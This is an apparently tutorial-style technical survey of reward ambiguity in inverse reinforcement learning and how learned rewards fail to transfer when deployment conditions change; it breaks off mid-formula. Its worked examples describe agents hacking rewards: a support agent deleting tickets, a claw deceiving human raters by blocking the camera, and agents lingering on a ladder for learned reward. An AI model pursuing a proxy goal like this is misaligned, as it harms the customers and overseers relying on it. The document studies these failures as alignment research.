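# Reward ambiguity that shows only after deployment conditions change

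## What it means for learned values to be ambiguous

Reward ambiguity, also called partial identifiability in the technical literature, occurs when several reward functions fit the same data equally well, however much data there is. A reward function is a rule that scores each step an agent takes by how good it is. For complicated tasks, developers of AI systems often cannot write such a rule by hand, so they use a program that infers it from examples of good behaviour or from people's judgments. The examples usually leave some questions open, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. These open questions may not affect what a system does while it stays in the conditions that produced the examples, but they can begin to matter when it gets a new tool, works for longer without supervision or moves to a new setting.

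### Rewards, policies and learning from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by collecting reward. In its standard model, the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and the agent takes an action in each state. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. For example, a robot that drives forward on ice may slide sideways one time in ten. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step, where s is the state before the action a and s′ is the state after it. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

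Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. With γ = 0.99 it counts as 9.8, so a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. The optimal policy has the highest expected total, and the regret of any other policy is how much lower its expected total is than the optimal policy's in the same situation.

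Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates this to the economists' idea of revealed preference. The inference needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It assumes that the demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after taking that action and then acting optimally, and β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. The demonstrator therefore makes mistakes that lose little reward more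 often than mistakes that lose a lot.

### When an ambiguity does no harm

Someone who wants a reward function only in order to compute the best policy can live with any reward function that has the same best policy as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a test. Let f stand for the data source: it takes a reward function and returns the data that this reward function would produce, such as the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator. Let g stand for the use: it takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy for the place where the system will run. The learning algorithm sees f(R\*), the data that the true reward R\* produces. With unlimited data it settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*), and nothing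 in the data favours R\* over R′. The data source suffices for the use if, for every pair of reward functions R₁ and R₂:

if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The reward functions that fit the data form the feasible set. The ambiguity is harmless when g gives the same answer for all of them, so that they all lead to the same result in use. This standard is strict because it fails if g gives different answers for any two rewards in the set, however far-fetched those rewards are. Skalse and Abate sketch a weaker version, in which the true reward comes from a known probability distribution and the learned reward only has to be close to it with high probability.

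The definition of g includes the deployment environment. Which policy is best depends on the available actions, the dynamics and the discount rate, so "the best policy before the update" and "the best policy after the update" are two different functions. A data source can suffice for one and fail for the other, even though neither the data nor the learned reward has changed. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of the demonstrator, the ambiguity does not affect the choice of an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data, provided the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes. They also prove that this guarantee no longer holds once the dynamics or the discount rate change, because rewards can differ in many ways that behaviour in one environment cannot reveal.

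### A support desk with a new tool

Suppose a software agent handles customer support tickets. For each ticket, it can solve the problem, ask the customer a question, or wait. Reward A is for solving problems, and reward B is for keeping the list of open tickets short. In training, the agent can shorten the list only by solving the customers' problems, so the two rewards have the same values. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each ticket as a single decision.

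| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the ticket | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a question | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the ticket (new tool) | −1 | 2 |

Before the new tool arrives, A and B assign the same reward to each available action, so neither demonstrations nor direct observation of the rewards can separate them. Under either reward, an optimal demonstrator solves every ticket, while a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 solves 55% of the tickets, asks a question on 25% and waits on 20%. The ambiguity is harmless at this stage because solving the ticket is the best action whichever reward the algorithm has learned.

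Then the company gives the agent a tool that deletes tickets. Deletion is worth −1 under A, since the customer still has the problem, and 2 under B, since the ticket is off the list at once. The tool creates a distinguishing situation, one where two goals that agreed in training recommend different behaviour. If the company meant A and the algorithm learned B, the agent deletes every ticket and earns −1 where it could have earned 1, a regret of 2 per ticket. If the company meant B and the algorithm learned A, the agent solves tickets for 1 each when it could have deleted them for 2, a regret of 1 per ticket. The company could not have learned anything about either regret from more tickets in the old system, however many it collected.

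The outcome also depends on how the agent uses the reward. If deletion is worth only 0.5 under B, the two rewards still differ by 1.5 points on the new tool, but solving the ticket is the best action under both. The ambiguity therefore stays harmless for an agent that always takes the best action. But an agent that chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would delete 7% of the tickets under A and 25% under B, so for that agent the same ambiguity fails the test.

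### Three kinds of condition change

A condition change is a difference between training and deployment in the available tools, the degree of autonomy or the environment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an overlapping description of deployment environments, which singles out a system's access (to the internet, cloud computing or outside tools), its permissions (to run code or move money, for instance) and the criticality of whatever it interacts with. More access or wider permissions can reveal a difference between two goals that did not show before. Greater criticality makes a divergence between the goals more harmful but does not itself cause one.

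New tools, such as the deletion tool, add actions that let the agent reach states it could not reach before. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states in training and deployment are very different, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to pick one solution among those that fit the data equally well.

More autonomy means fewer human checks, longer stretches of work, or both. In the support desk example, suppose the agent has the deletion tool, but a reviewer approves or blocks each deletion, and a blocked deletion is worth 0. If the reviewer approves a share p of the deletions, trying to delete is worth 2p under B. While p is below one half, that is less than the 1 point for solving the ticket, so solving the ticket is the best action under both A and B. When the company drops the review to save time,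 p rises to 1 and deletion becomes the best action under B, although the agent has gained no new tool.

Running an agent for longer than the episodes it trained on can also reveal that its reward was ambiguous. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a small grid world. Agents gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields protected them but earned nothing. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so always collecting shields worked about as well as collecting them only when monsters were present. In 200-step tests, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though it still collected some apples. Another agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to experience a world without monsters. It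 behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

A longer view can also matter through the discount rate (γ). Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can travel to its goal directly or by way of a stop. To put numbers on their example, suppose we add 90 points to any reward function for reaching the stop and subtract 100 for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so with γ = 0.9 it counts as 90, the two changes cancel, and every policy keeps its rank. With γ = 0.99 it counts as 99, so the route through the stop loses 9 points, which is enough to reverse any smaller advantage it had.

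New environments bring new dynamics or new inputs, such as tickets from a different group of customers. Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in dynamics with a slippery grid, on which the action "right" moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The other actions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further to the right and −1 for any step that ends further to the left. A second gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, and 1 for a straight step left and −2 for a diagonal one. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for the action "right", since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and their averages also match for every other action. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent maximizing the first reward goes right, while an agent maximizing the second goes left.

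### Two places where the ambiguity can sit

IRL produces an explicit reward function, which developers can store and inspect. In the support example, they could check what reward the function assigns to a deletion. Methods that learn a reward from people's comparisons of behaviour also produce an explicit reward function.

The goal that a trained policy acts on can also be ambiguous. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy until it earns high reward, but developers never write a goal into it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) compares two designs. Some agents plan by predicting the results of possible action sequences and scoring them with a separate learned reward model, which can be examined on its own. Others consist of a single neural network, with any goal or plan implicit in its weights. Saying that the second kind has a "goal"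 need not imply that it has a desire. For Shah and colleagues, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally.

A correct reward function does not settle this second ambiguity. Suppose the company's engineers write reward A by hand, including the −1 for deletion. Training does not include the deletion tool, so the −1 never applies, and a policy that acts on B earns the maximum reward. Which policy training produces then depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the network's random initial weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals when both have the same optimal policies under every training condition.

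When a language model learns from human feedback, ambiguity can arise both in the learned reward and in the goal the model acts on. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. If two different rewards fit the comparisons, the reward model may learn the wrong one. Even if it learns the right one, the language model may still act on a different goal that happened to earn the same scores.

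### Wrong rewards and incompetent agents

Some rewards are already wrong during training. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback to a policy that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so people mistakenly gave it high reward. The reward differed from the intended goal on behaviour that occurred in training, and a second camera would have revealed the difference. Closer observation would not have helped at the support desk, because A and B matched on everything the agent could do there.

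Bengio and colleagues call the first fault goal misspecification and contrast it with goal misgeneralisation, which they illustrate with an agent that ignored a coin and went to where the coin used to be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults. The distinction is also less sharp for explicit learned rewards. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking, at a high level, as doing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one, which also fits a support agent that maximises a learned reward B after the update. Close enough inspection can reveal a misspecified reward during training, but there is no evidence of whether the system learned A or B until conditions change.

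In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent acts incompetently in new conditions, whatever its goal. Shah and colleagues show both with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralization when they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the new bot past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

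It is still unsettled how poorly an agent must perform on the intended goal before the term applies. Di Langosco and colleagues' 2022 formal definition requires low reward but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* observes, does not define "low". Friedl and colleagues require the policy to be "very suboptimal" and also give no figure.

The right repair depends on which of the two failures an agent has. An incompetent agent would probably do better if it could predict the results of its actions more accurately. Ngo and colleagues warn that the same improvement could make matters worse in a planner with a systematically biased reward model, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

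## Theory: reward differences that one environment cannot reveal

A wrong reward function can go unnoticed in training because some changes to a reward have no effect on the training data. Skalse and colleagues list these changes for the main kinds of data and prove, in most cases, that the list is complete. A developer can use the list to work out which rewards an algorithm might have learned in place of the true one, and which new conditions would make the difference matter. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and a demonstrator or judge whose behavior exactly matches the algorithm's assumptions.

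### Changes to a reward that leave the data the same

Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, and the new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

with Φ = 0 wherever the episode ends. Over a whole run the additions cancel. Entering s′ adds γΦ(s′), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which by then counts γ times as much. All that remains is −Φ at the starting state, which no action can alter. As Skalse and Abate recount, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping keeps the same optimal policies under any dynamics. A new discount rate exposes it, because the bonus and the charge no longer match.

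Successor redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers) moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. The only condition is that the average stays the same for every state and action:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the next state, drawn from the training dynamics. If an action leads to two states with equal probability and earns 1 either way, rewards of 101 and −99 have the same average. They stop being equivalent as soon as one outcome becomes more likely than the other.

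A reward can also take any value on transitions that never occur in training. Some transitions are impossible because the action never leads from s to s′. Others are possible but unreachable because no run from the usual starting states reaches s. The deletion tool in the support-ticket example made an impossible transition possible. New permissions can do the same, and a new starting point can make unreachable states reachable.

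The widest class consists of all changes that preserve the optimal policies. R₂ belongs to it if there are numbers Ψ(s) such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is a best action under R₁. The numbers Ψ become the values of the states under the new reward. They can be anything, as long as the best actions reach them and all other actions fall short. In a one-step task, for example, three actions could be worth 3, 2 and 1 points, or 3, 1 and 2. An optimal demonstrator takes the first action in both cases. The difference matters once the first action is no longer available, perhaps because the agent has lost a tool, and it has to choose between the other two.

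### What each kind of data leaves open

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a fragment is a piece of a trajectory. Skalse and colleagues call comparisons noisy when a judge usually prefers the option with the higher total reward, and does so more reliably when the gap in reward is large.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator's choices in every state | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
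| A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices in every state | Shaping and successor redistribution |
| Recorded runs of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Shaping, successor redistribution, any reward on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, any reward on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any reward on impossible transitions |
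| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rescaling, any reward on impossible transitions and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in the same order |

Recordings of an optimal demonstrator constrain the reward even less than its full policy does. In states the demonstrator never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as a detour into those states is no better than staying on the demonstrated path. If a disturbance pushes an agent off that path, the agent therefore has very little information about the reward.

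It may seem odd that mistakes make the data more informative. The reason is that the rate of mistakes depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a judge compares a single step with an empty fragment, which is worth 0, and prefers the step with probability P. Then the reward for the step is

R = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)),

so with β = 1 a preference rate of 73% means a reward of 1. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. Knowing that outcome A is better than B, and B better than C, does not settle whether an even chance of A or C is better than B. For this reason error-free comparisons may not identify the best policy even in the training environment, if its outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of a reward.

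### A bonus that the agent pays back only in training

A shaped reward still gives the same optimal policies after the dynamics change if the reward function can depend on the next state. Many algorithms instead learn a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward in this form can lead to a suboptimal policy when the dynamics change.

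In an example task with γ = 0.9, action 1 leads from the start to state L and action 2 leads to state R. The episode ends after one more step. The true reward is 1 for action 2 and 0 for everything else. Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 at L and 0 elsewhere gives a new reward, which can be written as a function of states and actions.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
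| Action 1 from the start | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Action 2 from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Any action from L | 0 | −10 |
| Any action from R | 0 | 0 |

In training, action 1 earns a bonus of 9, then incurs a penalty of 10 on leaving L, discounted by 0.9, for a total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Action 2 earns 1. The true reward gives the same totals, so under either reward an optimal demonstrator chooses action 2, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time.

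Then the environment changes so that action 1 also leads to R. The agent still gets 9 for taking action 1, but it never passes through L, where the bonus would be subtracted. Action 1 now totals 9 while action 2 still totals 1, so the agent switches to action 1 and earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 1.

If the reward had still depended on the next state, the bonus would have been for arriving at L, and action 1 would have stopped earning it once it no longer led there. The error was crediting the bonus to the action itself. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories would not have revealed this, because the totals in training were right. Comparisons of the two first steps would have, because action 1 scores 8 points higher than the other action under the shaped reward but 1 point lower under the true reward.

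### How small a change in dynamics is enough

Successor redistribution leaves far more room for error than one misplaced bonus. Suppose we pick any number for each state and action. For any true reward and any training and deployment dynamics, Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues guarantees a second reward that differs from the true one only by successor redistribution in training. In deployment, this second reward's average over next states equals the chosen number wherever the dynamics have changed. The learned reward could therefore favour any behaviour where the dynamics have changed.

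To prove the theorem, fix one state and action whose dynamics have changed, and let r be the vector of rewards for all possible next states. Let p and q be the vectors of next-state probabilities in training and deployment. The training data determine only the average p · r, and the theorem requires q · r to equal the chosen number. Since p and q are different and each sums to 1, neither is a multiple of the other, so these two linear equations in r always have a solution.

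The slippery grid of Skalse and Abate is an example of this. Its two rewards became opposites when the share of diagonal steps fell from two thirds to zero. A much smaller change can have the same effect if the rewards are larger. Suppose a step to the right earns −19 if it is straight and 11 if it is diagonal, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. In training, the action "right" earns (−19 + 11 + 11)/3 = 1 on average. If the agent later slips 60% of the time, the average becomes 0.4 × (−19) + 0.6 × 11 = −1, so an agent maximizing this reward goes left. With rewards of −199 and 101, the same reversal happens when the agent slips 66% of the time.

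Skalse and Abate generalize this. They measure how differently two rewards rank the possible policies, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the greatest possible difference. Whatever the demonstrator did, the feasible set contains rewards whose difference under the new dynamics is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, even if the dynamics change in only one state. Similarly, an algorithm with a wrong model of the training dynamics can learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies even if the agent never leaves the training environment.

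These worst-case results don't establish how often an algorithm would choose a misleading reward. In the grid, a smaller change in dynamics requires a more extreme misleading reward, so a developer who knows that no step gains or loses more than 10 points can rule out both −19 and −199. An algorithm that prefers simple rewards might also avoid them, which helps if the true reward is simple.

The results cover any data that can be computed from the expected totals Q, including the choices of optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. They do not cover noisy comparisons of trajectories, where the judge sees how each step turned out. Comparing a straight step right with a diagonal one, for example, could distinguish the two rewards on the grid. By the table above, an ideal judge's comparisons determine the reward except for shaping and the values of unreachable transitions. If deployment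 changes only how often familiar transitions occur, a next-state reward learned from such a judge still leads to the right policy.

### A different view of the future

Similar results hold for shaping when the discount rate changes instead of the dynamics. In the example of the agent that can stop on the way to its goal, changing the rate from γ₁ to γ₂ changes the value of the route through the stop by (γ₁ − γ₂)X, where X is the penalty for leaving the stop. With X = 1,000, a change from 0.9 to 0.91 lowers that route's value by 10 points. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount rate again allows rewards that are as far apart as the scale permits, except in environments where the agent's actions never affect the next state.

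So far the demonstrator has discounted exponentially, with weight γᵗ on a reward t steps away. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which a hyperbolic discounter abandons a plan partway through. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

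They show that if a demonstrator uses any other kind of discounting, IRL generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This ambiguity can show even if the environment stays the same, because an assistant that plans consistently for someone who plans inconsistently is already using different discounting from theirs.

### Means that turn into ends

Comparisons of fragments do best in the table because the theory assumes that people judge only the reward within each fragment. People often also count what they expect to happen next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, model a person who scores a fragment by the reward in it plus the value V of the state where it stops. V measures how much reward will follow under the best policy, compared with the long-run average. A standard learning algorithm treats the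 whole score as reward. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and there are enough of them to connect all the states, the learned reward is V plus a constant. It then favors states from which the agent could earn a lot of reward, even if the agent never earns it.

The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which is worth a large amount M and returns it to the common state. The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always tries to move on and averages about 0.97. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it is 5. Under this reward, staying there yields 5 per step,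 while continuing through the goal averages about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is equivalent to (1 − w)r + wV, where r is the true reward, then for any fixed weight w above 0, however small, the agent ends up at −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. When the algorithm learns V itself and ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough.

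A reward can also include value harmlessly. Shaping with Φ = V produces the advantage function, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. This shaping preserves the optimal policies in the training environment because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves as well as adding the value of the state it reaches. A learned reward of V lacks that subtraction, so the agent can collect V at every step for as long as it stays in a good state. In practice, even the advantage function may be sensitive to approximation error. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage function.

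Treating means as ends is a mistake about how people answer, and a better model of their answers might correct it. But it can remain hidden in the same way as an ambiguity. If the agent in the three-state example could not stay at the intermediate state during training, it would go round under both the true reward and the faulty one. The difference would appear only when an update allowed it to stay there.

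The mistake is serious when the agent can rarely return to the states with high reward and can linger in states that have high value but little reward. Both conditions hold in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They needed the key to complete the level, but completing it would have ended the game and all further reward, while they kept receiving learned reward for waiting on the ladder. This case broadly fits the theory, though Marklund and colleagues caution that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real learned rewards and that their theorem on slight mixing covers only the three-state example.

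### Limiting what a reward can depend on

The strongest results on changed dynamics require rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, every outcome of an action in a given state has the same reward, so reward cannot be redistributed among outcomes. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem on changed dynamics does not apply in this case.

Restricting rewards to functions of state and action only partly solves the problem. The misleading reward in the two-action example met this restriction and still failed. Shaping and redistribution can combine to produce such rewards. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and redistribution then replaces γΦ(s′) with its average over the training dynamics. The resulting term, γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), is a function of state and action, but its values are computed from the training dynamics. In a deterministic environment, every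 possible shaping can take this form.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out many more alternatives. The shaped reward in the example paid 9 for one action and nothing extra for the other, which no function of the starting state can do. Fu and colleagues show that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the training dynamics link all the states, then the learned reward must equal the true one up to a constant. It will therefore produce the right policy under any dynamics. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

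The proof works for deterministic dynamics, but its conclusion can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose every action led to the same probability distribution over all the states. Every state would be linked to every other, but the demonstrator would have no reason to prefer any action, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward. The guarantee also does not cover states that did not exist in training, such as those a new tool makes possible.

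Fu and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, adversarial IRL. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its own steps look like the expert's. Inside the classifier is the function

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb any shaping and leave g as the reward to carry over. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g converges to the true reward plus a constant.

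The first test used small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after the transition probabilities changed. A version that learned a reward for states and actions recovered the advantage function instead, and its policy was only slightly better than random after the change. In a maze whose walls had moved, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. Rewards on states and actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which was now blocked.

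The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the learned state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average over five runs. A policy copied from an imitation learner scored −59. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward recovered much of the task but far from all of it.

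Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same, because such a reward cannot depend on whether an action is good or bad in itself. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892 without any transfer, against 1,840 for the version with rewards on states and actions.

Skalse and Abate therefore require, for all such restrictions, that the true reward belong to the restricted set and that the algorithm return a reward from that set. The same condition applies to restrictions aimed at the discount rate. For example, if only a single transition earns any reward, no two candidates differ by shaping, but few real tasks are like that. Skalse and colleagues add that putting more information into the state can usually make a task's reward depend only on the state. This does not help a learner whose data lack that information.

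The two-action example shows what happens when the state-only restriction is wrong. The true reward was for taking action 2, but in training action 2 was also the only way to reach R. A state-only learner could explain the demonstrations by giving R a reward of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which makes action 2 worth 1. After the change, both actions lead to R, so they have equal value under the learned reward, although only action 2 is worth anything under the true reward. The equal values would be correct if people had wanted the agent to reach R all along. The developer has to know from some other source whether people care about where the agent ends up or how it gets there.

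## Theory: how much variety in training makes a reward transfer

A second environment can supply some of the missing information. Suppose another demonstrator has the same reward, but the same actions have different consequences there. For each demonstrator, the rewards that explain their choices form a feasible set. The true reward belongs to both sets, so a learner can discard every reward outside their intersection.

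In the two-action example, the misleading reward gave 9 for action 1 and subtracted 10 on leaving state L. Demonstrations in the changed environment, where both actions lead to R, would quickly show that this reward is wrong. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would still take action 2 there 73% of the time under the true reward, but only about once in 3,000 choices under the misleading one.

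### What two experts can settle

Most results on this question assume an expert who earns a small bonus for keeping its choices random, a model called entropy regularization. Like a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, this expert takes better actions more often but never rules any action out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward on states and actions that fits such an expert's policy π. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the policy and makes these numbers the values of the states:

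f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)],

where λ is the size of the bonus for randomness and S′ is the next state. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 80 independent facts, which leaves one free number per state.

These free numbers are a form of potential shaping, with the next state's share averaged over the dynamics, so a change to the reward that stays hidden in one environment may show in another. Adding the same constant to every reward stays hidden in all environments, but this is harmless in a task without an end because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount rates, determine the reward up to such a constant. *Utilizing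 Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the requirement on the environments in terms of shaping, stating that, apart from trivial cases, no shaping in the first environment may coincide with a shaping in the second.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when two environments are different enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with a test that a computer can run. Let P₀ and P₁ be tables of the two environments' dynamics, with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each next state. Let E be a table of the same shape with a 1 in the column of the current state and 0 elsewhere.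 The columns of E − γP₀ generate all the changes that the first environment hides. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and the rank counts independent columns. Each environment contributes |S| hidden directions, and the constant is always among both sets, so 2|S| − 1 is the highest rank possible. A lower rank means that the environments hide some other change in common.

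The two environments in the two-action example cannot distinguish the true reward from one that subtracts 9 from both first steps and adds 10 to any step from L or R. With γ = 0.9, the later 10 is worth 9 at the first step, so action 1 still totals 0 and action 2 still totals 1 in both environments. If action 2 ends the episode at once in a third environment, the agent gets 1 − 9 = −8 for it and never receives the 10. The agent therefore prefers action 1 and loses the 1 point of true reward it could have had.

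Demonstrations from more environments do not always help identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations cannot identify it when the state includes exogenous variables, which the agent cannot influence. At the support desk, for example, suppose that no agent affects how many new customers write in. Whether the company values a quiet day then makes no difference to any choice, so demonstrations from a hundred such desks would not reveal it. The company's preference begins to matter when the agent is allowed to switch off the contact form.

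Rolland and colleagues point out that a single expert who adapts as the environment changes would provide the same information as two different experts. They mention simulations of robots with varying friction or mass, which researchers already use for other purposes.

### A reversed reward that passes the test

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's action probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition can fail badly when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

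Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The expert earns 1 point per step in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with γ = 0.9. In the first training environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 25%, but taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β (unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann rule).

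Reversing the sign of the reward, so that state 1 subtracts a point, barely changes the expert's behavior when β is small. In the first environment, the expert has no influence over the next state and chooses at random under either reward. In the second, with β = 0.01, it has almost no influence, and in state 0 it takes action 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Although the rank condition holds for every β above 0, a learner would need tens of thousands of observed choices to tell these two rewards apart with any confidence.

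In the new environment, action 0 keeps an agent in state 0, while action 1 takes it to state 1 for good. An agent with the true reward soon leaves for state 1. An agent with the reversed reward stays in state 0 with a probability of about 96% at each step. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses about 4.81 points of a possible 16.2, counting the bonus for randomness. The entire loss comes from runs that start in state 0. (The formula in the paper places the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The reported 4.81 matches the version described here.)

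### Angles between environments

The problem resembles finding a ship from two compass bearings. Each bearing gives a line, and the ship is where the lines cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, a slight error in either bearing moves the crossing point a long way. In the two-state example, each expert also narrows the reward to a line, once constants are set aside. If the learned reward lies within a distance e of both lines, it can be as far as e/sin(θ/2) from the true reward, where θ is the angle between the lines. This distance is 1.4e at 90 degrees and 57e at 2 degrees.

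With more states, the hidden changes form a space of many dimensions, and describing how two such spaces are oriented relative to each other takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the ones already chosen from their spaces, and so on. For two environments, the first angle is always zero because the constant change is hidden in both. If the second is small, the environments nearly share another hidden change. If even the largest is small, their hidden changes are almost the same.

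Two environments can have very different dynamics and still have no angle between them. When β = 0 in the example, one environment leads to state 0 with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%, but both hide the same reward changes because the expert controls nothing in either.

The first theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour concerns transfer to any dynamics. Suppose that, judged by the learned reward, the regret of each of two experts is at most ε̂. An agent trained on that reward in any new environment with the same states and actions then has a true regret of at most

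ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

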